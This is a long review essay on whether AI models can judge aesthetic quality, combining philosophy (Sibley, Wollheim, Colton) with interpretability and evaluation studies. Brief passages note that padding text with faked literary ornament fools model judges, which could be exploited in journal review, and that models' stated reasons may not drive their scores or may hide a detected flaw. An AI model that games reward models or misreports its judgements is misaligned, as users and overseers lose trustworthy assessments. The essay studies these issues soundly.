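One might object that a trained network is itself a rule, since it turns numbers that describe only a script's ordinary features into a score. If its scores were always right, there would be a sufficient condition for "graceful" after all. Sibley agrees that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features, down to the exact shade or curve. It would then be strange if two indistinguishable paintings differed in grace, so some pattern probably connects the features with the quality. His thesis is most plausible as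 the claim that nobody can state this pattern and use it to prove that a work is graceful. He might have rejected that reading, because he insists that the obstacle is not just complexity.

Sibley also describes a man who has no taste and wants to hide it. The man works out some generalisations by careful observation and often says the right thing. Even so, "he has not seen, but guessed, that the object is delicate". A slight change to the object could ruin his calculations at any time. Someone could also deceive him by calling an object delicate when it was not and inventing an explanation.

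The example of this man is the paper's best argument against a learned score, since he too finds patterns in other people's judgements. But an experimenter can test for his weaknesses. He lacks two of the four abilities in the working test of understanding: knowing which changes would help or harm, and not being fooled when the usual signs are faked. A model that had both would not be guessing as he does.

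Sibley says that children can learn aesthetic words only because they already respond to things, for example by skipping or clapping to music and delighting in sunsets. The man without taste and a network also lack these responses. A network has only records of them, in what people wrote and which works they preferred. Whether those records are enough to learn from is an empirical question. The lack of delight may matter more for what a system aims at than for what it knows. In Sibley's comparison, the man without taste has no more reason to choose graceful things for himself than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places.

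A model's skill as a critic does not show whether it perceives the qualities it describes. According to Sibley, critics point out details, offer metaphors, make comparisons and repeat themselves in different words until the audience sees the quality for itself. A model can do all of this in writing. If a reader then notices why a scene is tense, the criticism has succeeded, whether or not the model detected the tension.

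### Whether a judge must experience the work

In 1980 the philosopher Richard Wollheim gave the name "acquaintance principle" to the idea that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the work. On this principle, people can pass such judgements on to one another only within narrow limits. It would explain why "it's a deeply moving film, but I haven't seen it" sounds odd. Applied to AI, the principle gives a short argument:

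1. Only someone who has experienced a film can judge its artistic value.
2. A language model has not experienced any film.
3. So a language model cannot judge a film's artistic value.

People's reliance on testimony counts against the first premise. Someone who buys a ticket because he trusts a critic's recommendation seems to know that the film is good before seeing it. A defender of the principle could reply that the viewer knows only that he will probably like it, but that seems too weak if the critic is almost always right and has called the film a masterpiece.

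Another defence is that people can know from testimony that a film is good, but break a convention if they present a borrowed verdict as their own. This explains why the sentence about the moving film sounds odd. It also undermines the argument against models, because a lack of experience would not prevent a model from knowing that a film is good. The model would only be wrong to write as if it had seen the film.

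The second premise covers two situations. A model that praises *Blade Runner* because it was trained on decades of reviews is relying on testimony. But a model that assesses an unreleased script can't rely on testimony about that script, because nobody has reviewed it. It works from the script itself, though a script is only part of a film. Whether processing a script counts as experiencing it depends on whether experience has to include feeling, and on that point the argument from acquaintance needs support from Kant.

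### Beauty, emotion and the body

Researchers can at least check whether models' judgements of beauty go with the same reported feelings as people's. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) did this with photographs in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*. Interoceptive means relating to the sense of the inside of one's own body. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 511 Japanese-speaking participants each saw 18 of 347 photographs, rated their beauty from 1 to 9, chose the three strongest of 32 emotions and clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something.

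Abe and colleagues put similar questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, leading models in mid-2025. The models scored how strongly each of seven body parts was associated with each photograph. The researchers then calculated how closely beauty ratings correlated with each emotion and body part across all the photographs.

The models were good at predicting the average person's rating, apart from being too generous. The line that best fits the results is

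models' average = 0.97 × people's average + 1.36

so a photograph that people rated 5 would get about 6.2 from the models. A typical participant's rating was closer to the models' ratings than to another participant's, although the average of all the people was closer still. This is what one would expect of something that has learned the joint verdict of a crowd. It is not Hume's joint verdict, since nobody selected the participants for their taste.

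The connections between beauty and emotion were also broadly similar for people and models. Beauty went with joy, admiration and satisfaction, and ugliness with disgust and disappointment. The exception was awe, which had no significant connection with beauty in people's answers but a strong positive one in those of all three models. Abe and colleagues suggest that the models may be following writing about aesthetics, which often links awe with beauty. If so, the models learned what people write about awe rather than what people report when they feel it.

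The results for bodily sensations were very different. In people, beauty was significantly associated only with sensations in the upper abdomen. None of the models showed this association. Instead, in many of their answers, greater beauty went with weaker sensations in the hands and feet.

This difference is hard to interpret, partly because people clicked where they felt something, while the models rated associations. The researchers also converted each set of answers into shares of a total, so a higher number for the head lowers the shares of the hands and feet. Training may also have affected the answers. Abe and colleagues point out that Anthropic's published principles for Claude once included a preference for responses that did not imply having a body. The study used everyday photographs and models from 2025, so newer models, or models judging a whole film, might respond differently.

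The models in the study came close to people's average ratings of beauty without reproducing the pattern of bodily sensation that accompanies those ratings in people. A system therefore does not need to reproduce that pattern to predict what people will find beautiful. This is consistent with Kant's view, because he never claimed that predicting other people's pleasure required feeling pleasure. It is evidence against the more common assumption that a system without a body must misjudge beauty.

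### Must a creative program appreciate its own work?

Computational creativity is the field that builds software to write poems, paint or compose. In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems* (2008), Simon Colton argued that researchers should assess a program by how it produces its work as well as by the work itself. Colton, who had built an automated painter and a program that made mathematical discoveries, proposed that creative behaviour rests on skill, appreciation and imagination, like a tripod on its three legs.

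One of his thought experiments shows why the process might matter. Two nearly identical paintings of dots hang in an exhibition. In one, the artist placed the dots at random, and in the other, their positions represent the artist's friendships. He thought buyers would prefer the second. They might, but that preference could show that they value the story behind a painting, not that the second artist was more creative.

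Appreciation is the requirement closest to understanding success. A program that produces a thousand stories and cannot tell which are any good has, at most, skill and imagination. But Colton was concerned with how people perceive software, as the title of his paper suggests, and a program might only appear to appreciate its work. It could print a paragraph about why it rejected an earlier draft when no earlier draft existed. *Evaluating Computational Creativity* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2018) gives the field's usual definition as the study of systems whose behaviour "unbiased observers would deem to be creative". This definition does not exclude such a program. Colin Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Kent, points out that definitions comparing software with creative people face a further difficulty, because people are creative in many different ways.

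In *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, Colton, Cook and colleagues defend the focus on observers. They argue that creativity is an essentially contested concept, one whose scope people will always disagree about, so how people see a program's process and products is central. They add that observers can be biased against work by software, and that contests between human and machine work have made this bias worse. This is a good reason to study observers, but appreciation does not have to be a matter of how a system appears to them. In a system like *StoryAlign*, where a reward model chooses among finished stories, an experimenter can replace its choice with a random one. If good readers like the results just as much, the system's apparent appreciation was contributing nothing.

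## What has been found inside models that write reviews and verse

Researchers can test whether a system's choice matters by replacing it with a random one. They can run the same kind of test inside a network by changing one pattern of activity and seeing whether the output changes, and they have done so with models that write reviews and models that write rhyming couplets.

### The sentiment neuron

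In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafał Józefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They wanted to know whether such a low-level task could teach a network anything about the meaning of a text. Their paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, describes a network with 4,096 units, each holding a number. The network reads a review one character at a time, updates the numbers at each step and uses them to assign a probability to every possible next character. Training took a month, and the researchers never labelled a review as favourable or unfavourable.

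They then looked for what the trained network had stored. They ran sentences from film reviews through it, which people had already marked as positive or negative, and fitted a simple classifier to the 4,096 numbers *h*:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

A high score counts as positive. The fitting procedure penalised large weights in a way that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero, and surprisingly few units kept a nonzero weight. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that one unit predicted sentiment almost by itself.

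The researchers tested this unit on full-length reviews from IMDb. Its final values formed two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative, and a single cut-off between them classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points.

| Film-review data | One unit | All 4,096 units | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, full reviews | 92.30% | 92.88% | 91.87% for a strong method based on short phrases; 94.09% for the best |
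| Rotten Tomatoes, sentences | not reported | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two grades | not reported | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, five grades | not reported | 52.9% | 53.6% |

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the network had an advantage at separating positive from negative sentences, but it disappeared when the classifier had to choose among five grades of sentiment.

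The unit did more than count positive and negative words. Its value changed sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous", but also at the ends of sentences. In "about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

High accuracy does not show that the network relied on the unit when it wrote, so the researchers had the network generate reviews while they held the unit at 1 or at −1. With the unit at 1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and with the unit at −1, it produced "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

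The network formed and used a measure of customer satisfaction that nobody had programmed, probably because a reviewer's mood helps to predict the rest of the review. A second network with almost the same settings developed a unit that scored 92.42% on IMDb, so the result was probably not an accident of one training run.

However, the unit tracked the reviewer's approval, not the product's quality. If one critic praised *Blade Runner* in 1982 and another panned it, an accurate unit would be positive for the first review and negative for the second. The unit's value is also a single number, which doesn't include the reviewer's reasons. Complaints about a clumsy voice-over and a lost parcel would both lower it. One review that the network wrote with the unit held at 1 is consistently enthusiastic, but no product fits its description. It praises the look of a weapon, recommends it to role-players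 and ends "A must watch for any man who love Chess!"

What the network learned also depended heavily on its training text. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy hardly improved after about ten labelled examples, and a simple classifier based on common phrases eventually did slightly better. The researchers suggested that the network had missed things like hospitality, which rarely come up in product reviews. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to represent the exact sentiment of a review.

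### Reading out a property and changing it

Most language models now use a different design, the transformer, which keeps a separate list of numbers for each token and passes information between tokens. A property such as sentiment is often spread over many of these numbers, so researchers look for a direction instead of a single unit. If the numbers for a token are the coordinates of a point, a sentiment direction is a line along which sentiment changes from negative to positive.

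Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found such a direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small transformers. They filled a template, "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", with either positive or negative words. Their simplest method was to subtract one average from the other:

direction = average activity for positive words − average activity for negative words

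A new token's sentiment reading is its position along this line. Four other methods gave similar directions. A direction found from 60 English adjectives also gave sensible readings for the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. The readings took account of negation. In "You never fail", "fail" was negative at first but became positive after a few layers of processing.

These results show that a researcher can read sentiment out of the network, but a probe may pick up a by-product that has no effect on the output. To show that the network uses this information, researchers have to change it inside the network and see whether the output changes, as with Othello-GPT's internal board.

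In one of three interventions, called patching, Tigges and colleagues ran a positive and a negative text through the model and copied the sentiment reading from one run into the other. With a direction tuned for the purpose, this reversed every prediction on the template sentences and 53.5% of those on real phrases from film reviews. A random direction reversed 0.6% of the predictions on the real phrases, so disturbing the network arbitrarily does not explain the effect.

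When researchers removed the model's internal representation of sentiment, it lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. A model that started at 100% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, would fall to 62%. Removing the representation only at commas reduced above-chance accuracy by 36%. The model was apparently storing a summary of the opinion so far at punctuation marks, which have no sentiment of their own.

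Finally, they steered the model by adding to its activity along the direction. They gave it the start of an enthusiastic film review to continue. The more they pushed in the negative direction, the more negative the continuation became, though it stayed reasonably coherent.

Nearly half of the predictions on real phrases stayed the same after the patching, so one direction probably does not capture everything a model represents about sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this possibility using pairs of sentences that describe the same event but differ in sentiment and in how they express it.

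It also matters whose sentiment a pattern represents. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or to the user, and that a pattern can affect the text without the system feeling anything. An enthusiastic review of a tragedy contains a lot of grief. If an experimenter found a pattern for sadness in a reviewing model and showed that it shaped the review, they would still not know whether the model treated the sadness as a strength or a weakness of the film.

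Models that represent the same features can also differ greatly in performance. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned in different ways to detect an author's style. One performed about four times as well as another, but probes recovered word length, punctuation and similar features equally well from both. The better model probably made better use of these features.

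### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Unlike most sentences in a review, the second line of a couplet has to rhyme as well as make sense, so it helps to choose the last word first. A language model writes one token at a time, and it might improvise until it reaches the end of the line and only then look for a rhyme.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the experiment. The model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers had trained a second network to separate the model's activity into features, patterns that mostly correspond to one recognisable concept each. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

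The researchers then suppressed those two features and added one for "green". This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems, so the model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

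Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that predicting a later word from a network's activity is not enough to show planning. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output far in advance, but the model would not have planned anything. They count it as planning only if a pattern in the network's activity causes the later word and also shapes the words before it so that the later word fits.

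They tested this on Qwen-3, a family of open models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter version has features for "accountant" before it writes the article. Removing such features made it worse at choosing "an" over "a". Strengthening them when a model had wrongly chosen "a" often corrected the mistake, even in smaller versions. The model was therefore choosing the article to suit the word that would follow.

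In a test on couplets, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with features for a different sound. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the models carried a sound forward without writing towards a particular ending.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes and patching on three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this switched up to 63% of completions to the other rhyme, though they tried only five pairs of couplets. They traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information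 from one token to another. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the same change had almost no effect. Those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout and did not use the information that probes detected at the line break to choose the rhyme.

Results from smaller models are also mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that researchers could change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Jacopin found no plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he strengthened the feature for a rhyming word there, the models nearly always used the word at the start of the next line and left the rhyme at the end unchanged. He treats this as a limit on where the Anthropic result holds rather than a refutation, which is reasonable because his models were far smaller than Claude and he had to find the features by a different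 method.

A Gemma model plans at the line break but a Llama model more than twice as large does not, so size alone does not make a model plan. The experiments cover Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

A model that plans every rhyme may still be unable to distinguish a good poem from a bad one. Most of these researchers used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether words rhyme, but no similar tool can check whether a rhyme is funny, forced or moving.

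### The search for quality itself

A few researchers have looked inside models for signs of quality, style and storytelling. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model to evaluate student essays that people had marked, then trained probes to predict the marks from the model's internal activity. The essays answered eight questions, and the researchers tested each probe on a question it had not been trained on. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the markers averaged 0.654 for the best model, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier system.

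This is some evidence that models can recognise success in new cases, but it has three weaknesses. The researchers trained a probe for every attention head (1,024 in one of the models) and reported whichever did best on the test essays, which they acknowledge makes the comparison with earlier systems unfair. The probes also show only that the information is present in the models, not that the models use it. Finally, a school marker's standard, which includes spelling and punctuation, is very different from the artistic value of a film.

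A pattern that distinguishes good writing may not help to produce it. In *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025), the small model GPT-2 Medium processed Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and an imitation by GPT-4. Enkhbayar picked out units that responded differently to the two. Switching off 50 of them raised a score for the literary style of the model's own prose from 0.793 to 0.997, although one might expect it to fall. The experiment is weak, though. About four-fifths of the units passed the basic test for telling the texts apart, so passing it means little. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the strongest unit, and it measures style by features such as word length and the number of commas and semicolons. No reader judged the prose, so the score may have risen without the writing improving.

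Other interventions have changed recognisable traits of stories. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, disabled the parts of three models that were most active on story-like text. The models then wrote less story-like text, and their predictions worsened more on stories than on other writing. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports single features that control defamiliarisation, describing a familiar thing as if it were strange. The search found no such feature for free indirect discourse, in which the narrator's sentences take on a character's voice. That technique may depend on the structure of a whole passage.

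A model that can make a scene strange on demand has part of what it needs to know which changes would help, but it must also recognise when strangeness would improve the scene. In these experiments, the researcher decides that. Researchers also chose the change in *CreativityNeuro* (2026), where they altered models' weights and human raters found the results more original and surprising. On one task, originality rose by an average of 0.4 standard deviations across six models. The raters' judgments are better evidence of improvement than a count of semicolons.

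Interventions could also test whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that drive its judgement. *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) found that models' stated reasons for literary ratings do not always match what moves their scores. If a model cites an intrusive voice-over as its reason for marking down a script, an experimenter could look for a pattern inside the model that represents the voice-over, remove that pattern and see whether the verdict improves. The sentiment experiments come closest to this, but they explain why a model classed a review as favourable, which is a much easier question than why the film deserved a favourable review.

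The question with the least evidence is whether a model can avoid being fooled when the usual signs are faked. The sentiment neuron would respond to a paid reviewer's false enthusiasm exactly as it does to real enthusiasm, because its only input is the text. A pattern that predicts high ratings might be fooled as easily, particularly in a model that researchers have trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model. To test whether a pattern tracks quality, an experimenter could add false signs of quality to a weak script. If the pattern became more active and the model's verdict more favourable, the model would have been fooled. If only the verdict improved, the model may have detected the weakness and praised the script anyway, and the review alone would not reveal the difference.

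## Tests of whether models can tell good writing from bad

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, used three plain sentences about a man in the rain to test whether false signs of quality would fool OpenAI's GPT models.

### Faked signs of literary quality

Heilig started with "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a report from the news agency AFP, he rewrote this in increasingly far-fetched ways, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The models rated each version out of 10 for literary quality, and he repeated the tests many times. They consistently gave higher ratings to nonsense. For example, they gave a high rating to an extreme version that included the almost meaningless words "Goetterdaemmerung's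 corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

The models were wrong to give high ratings to text that had stopped making sense. They did so even when set to reason through the question in writing before answering. A low rating for the original sentences would be reasonable, and a little film-noir atmosphere might improve them.

Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked GPT to evaluate them. The nonsense changed those evaluations too, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. When asked about literary quality, the models might be treating the text as experimental writing, since experimental writers have published stranger sentences. That defence doesn't explain the results for arguments, because nobody evaluating an argument has a reason to reward experimental style.

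AFP reported the work before peer review. The tests covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. The weakness therefore lasted through several releases, but other companies' models may not share it. GPT may also have learned parts of the test. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT labelled some of his phrases a "literary experiment". Someone at OpenAI may have modified the chatbot to recognise them, or his published phrases may have entered its training data. In either case, a model could give those phrases low ratings and still rate similar new ones highly.

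Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, agrees that such text can bypass a model's judgement. But he doubts that people are very different, because almost every form of intelligence has blind spots and biases. He worries that someone could deliberately exploit the weakness when models work with little human oversight, such as when they review submissions to academic journals.

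A direct test of Shevlin's suggestion would give people the same sentences. *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020) reports a related experiment that used short, anonymous fragments of novels. Readers agreed about which phrases stood out but sometimes disagreed about how literary they were, so a reader could notice a striking phrase without admiring it. This is some evidence against Shevlin's suggestion, but the fragments came from real novels. The experiment was also small, and its conclusion calls for more novels, fragments and readers.

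### Original phrases and phrases that do not work

A study of professional writers gives better evidence about whether unusual wording misleads people. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages of fiction closely and judge individual expressions. Fifty passages of about 400 words each came from *New Yorker* stories, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote another fifty on the same subjects. A smaller follow-up added ten passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

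The writers judged whether each expression made sense on its own, worked in its context, and was original. Saakyan and colleagues counted an expression as creative only if it met all three criteria. They also measured how unusual its wording was by comparing it with the trillions of words in the OLMo models' training data.

Readers were more likely to call an expression creative if its wording was unusual, but unusual wording was a weak guide to their verdicts. About 91% of verdicts on the quarter of expressions with the most unusual wording were "not creative". Some very ordinary wording counted as creative, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here", which one writer admired for showing a narrator's emotional distance from his partner. These readers did not reward strangeness for its own sake. But the survey asked them directly whether each expression made sense, and people asked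 only to rate "literary quality" may be easier to impress.

Saakyan and colleagues then tested five leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Given a passage, each model had to list the expressions that the writers had found original. In a separate task, it had to list the expressions that did not work in context. This task is close to a script editor's job, because an editor has to find what is wrong before suggesting a fix.

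The researchers scored each list with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's listed expressions that the writers had also marked. Recall is the share of the writers' marked expressions that the model found. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the writers marked ten expressions and a model listed eight, four of them correctly. Its precision is 4/8, or 0.5, and its recall is 4/10, or 0.4, so its F1 is about 0.44, which researchers often multiply by 100 and report as 44. If only one of the eight were correct, the score would be 11. A model cannot get a high F1 by listing every phrase in the passage, because its precision would be very low, or by listing only the phrase it rates most likely to be correct, because its recall would be very low.

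The leading models scored above 40 on original expressions but below 20 on expressions that did not work in context. GPT-5, with a few worked examples in its prompt, scored about 41.3 on the first task and 13.5 on the second.

The gap is large, but the two tasks were not equally hard. Random guessing scored 9.6 on original expressions and only 2.3 on faulty ones, so GPT-5 did about four times as well as chance on the first task and six times as well on the second. This shows some ability to find faults. A perfect score was not realistic, because a model would have had to reproduce every writer's personal marks. Still, an author who relied on a list of faults that scored 13.5 would correct many phrases these writers did not object to, or leave most of the real problems uncorrected.

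This pattern may help to explain Heilig's result, since GPT-5 took part in both experiments. A judge that is fairly good at noticing originality but poor at noticing when a phrase fails in its context would tend to overrate impressive nonsense. GPT-5 also produced phrases of this kind. In one passage, a character said the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which the study lists among the expressions that did not work in context.

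Saakyan and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5's lists predicted which of two passages people preferred. They used existing comparisons in which three expert writers chose between imitations of famous authors, one by a trained writer and one by a model. The experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 found more original expressions for its length, but the number of faults it found did not predict their choices. In a different set of comparisons, ordinary chatbot users tended to prefer the passage with fewer of these faults. GPT-5 was apparently detecting something that ordinary users dislike, though it was a poor guide to what bothered the experts.

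### Model judges' preference for AI stories

A judge could be weak at finding faulty phrases and still recognise a good story as a whole. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested this with 200 short stories. Half came from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories that people wrote in response to short prompts, and five language models wrote the other half. People and a model judge rated the stories for creativity and ten related qualities, with 5 as the top mark. Neither had any information about who wrote which story. The average ratings were:

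| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Model judge: human stories | Model judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
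| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the two groups of stories about equally in quality. The only statistically significant differences were in authenticity and elaboration, where the AI stories scored higher, and with eleven comparisons one of these could easily be due to chance. The model judge rated the AI stories significantly higher for every quality.

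The judge's preference for the AI stories was sometimes small. Its gap on creativity was 0.10, about the same as the people's gap of 0.11, and on elaboration the people's gap was bigger. The judge had given the human stories 4.90 for creativity, so it had little room to score the AI stories higher. More notably, it gave every AI story the maximum for six qualities, including originality and creativity, so a studio could not use its scores to choose the most creative of a hundred AI stories.

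Tutone and colleagues call the result a self-preference bias. That name may be too specific, because the stories came from five different models and all of them got full marks on those six qualities. The judge seems to have favoured language models' writing in general. It is also possible that the AI stories were more polished and deserved their marks, but the people who read the same stories mostly saw no clear difference.

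The judge might still have been useful for ranking the stories that people wrote, since its ratings of those varied more. The researchers measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at pairs of stories and asks whether the judge and the people put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

This version does not account for ties, but the one used in the study does. A value of 1 means complete agreement on the order, and 0 is what chance would give. The highest value was 0.31, for elaboration. Without ties, that would mean the same order for about 66 pairs in every 100, compared with 50 by chance. Creativity reached 0.23, or about 62 pairs in 100, and surprise only 0.01.

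The judge's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with its elaboration ratings and not at all with its surprise ratings, so elaboration seems to have had a large influence on what it called creative. Elaboration is one of the easier qualities to judge from the surface of a text, because it depends partly on length and detail. People's creativity ratings were more closely tied to novelty, originality, surprise and value. Even where the judge and the people gave similar scores, they may have been scoring different things.

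The researchers also calculated how well the judge model could predict each story's words. Stories that it predicted less well tended to get lower ratings for originality and novelty, though one might expect the opposite. This could partly explain why the judge favoured AI stories, since language models can usually predict each other's text fairly well. But predictability can't fully explain model judges' high ratings, because Heilig's nonsense also got high ratings and must be very hard to predict.

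Mathematical formulas did no better than the judge. The Creativity Index, which scores a text by how little of its wording already appears elsewhere, had a correlation of only 0.07 with people's creativity ratings. In the comparisons Saakyan and colleagues used, however, the index helped predict which passages expert writers preferred, although GPT-5's count of original expressions predicted this slightly better. How useful the index is seems to depend on the texts and the readers.

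The finding that people could hardly tell human stories from AI ones also depends on which human stories were used. In the study by Saakyan and colleagues, the odds that a professional writer would call an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the *New Yorker* authors. That comparison used only ten AI passages, but its human writing was much stronger than stories written to online prompts.

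### Which changes lower a model's rating

All of these tests ask a model to judge a text as it stands. Moëll went further by weakening good prose in specific ways and measuring how far the model's rating fell. This partly tests whether a model knows what changes would harm a work. Moëll tested DeepSeek R1 and Qwen QwQ, which both write out their reasoning before they answer.

Moëll first had DeepSeek R1 sort 30 texts into six levels, from fiction by authors such as Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf down to anonymous forum posts. It put 24 of them in the expected level. This is weak evidence that it recognises quality, because the levels are also different kinds of writing, and a model that could only tell a novel from a news report and a forum post would do well.

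The next experiment avoids that problem by comparing each text with altered versions of itself. Moëll took five well-known literary passages and made six versions of each. Five versions each had one weakness: simpler vocabulary, a flatter rhythm, no imagery, a generic voice or a simpler structure. The sixth combined them all. DeepSeek R1 rated the texts in five runs on a ten-point scale. Its ratings fell by an average of 2.8 points for simpler structure, 2.3 for a generic voice and only 0.41 for simpler vocabulary. They fell by 5.6 for the version with every weakness. Qwen QwQ showed broadly the same pattern.

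Removing the author's voice lowered the score of Woolf's passage by 5.7 points and that of George Orwell's by only 0.4. A critic might well agree, since Orwell was known for a plain style and Woolf for a distinctive one. In this respect the model did better than a checklist that subtracts the same number of points every time, and came closer to what Sibley would expect of a critic, for whom the same feature can matter in one work and not in another.

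The order of the losses is not certain, because there is no common unit for weakening. The structure may have lost more points simply because Moëll changed it more. A generic voice also makes a famous passage harder to recognise, which may explain some of the loss. Moëll only made admired prose worse, so a model could do well by treating any departure from a classic as damage, even if it couldn't choose the revision that would improve a mediocre scene.

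### Whether the stated reasons drive the rating

DeepSeek R1 praised the vocabulary of these passages in its written reasoning, but its ratings hardly changed when the vocabulary became simpler. Moëll treats this as a possible sign that the score does not come from the stated reasons.

A more charitable explanation is that the literary texts in Moëll's collection already used fairly simple language. A standard formula based on word and sentence length put them at the reading level of a twelve- or thirteen-year-old, well below the news reports. If the model was praising the precision of plain words, replacing them with other plain words might do little harm. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by replacing precise words with equally simple but less accurate ones.

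The small effect of vocabulary seems to conflict with Heilig's experiment, in which elaborate words raised the ratings. Differences between the models may explain some of this, but the original texts were also very different. A passage by Woolf still has structure and voice to support its rating without the difficult words. Heilig's text about a man in the rain has almost nothing to support its rating, so any ornament makes a big difference.

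DeepSeek R1's reasoning also applies a standard that could make it easy to fool. Moëll found that it put deliberate choices above correctness, so it gave competent news writing about 6 out of 10 and literary writing that took risks 9 or 10. The standard is respectable, but a judge using it must also tell risks that succeed from risks that fail, and the close-reading tests suggest that models have difficulty with this.

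### Authors' names and labels

A famous name is another sign of quality that can influence a judge. DeepSeek R1 was not given the authors' names for the texts in Moëll's collection, but in 6 of the 30 cases it named the author or the work in its reasoning. These six included four of the five literary texts, which received an average score of 9.5. The model did not name the author or title of the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, and gave it 8. It also reclassified an essay by Orwell from journalism to literature after identifying him.

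Six cases are too few to prove anything, and the recognised passages may simply be better. Moëll therefore wrote imitations of the five novelists with new characters and subjects. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. Moëll acknowledges that the imitations are not as good as the originals, which must explain some of the difference. The imitation of Morrison averaged 9.0 and the one of Kazuo Ishiguro 5.8, so the model did not give every unfamiliar text the same low mark.

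A cleaner experiment would attach different names to the same text, and researchers have done this with human readers. Politis' *Η πολυτέλεια της ανθρώπινης υπογραφής*, a Greek-language newspaper column, describes a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. Each of 1,682 Americans read one story of about 1,000 words. Three of the stories were published works by people, and GPT-4 wrote three others using their themes and some of their narrative elements. The researchers told some readers that a person had written their story and told the others that ChatGPT had, but this was true only half the time.

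Readers gave higher ratings to stories labelled as human-written, whoever had written them, even though they rated GPT-4's stories above the human ones overall. The study used only three pairs of stories, so it cannot show how GPT-4 compares with human authors in general. The same story appeared under both labels, so the effect of the label does not depend on which author is better.

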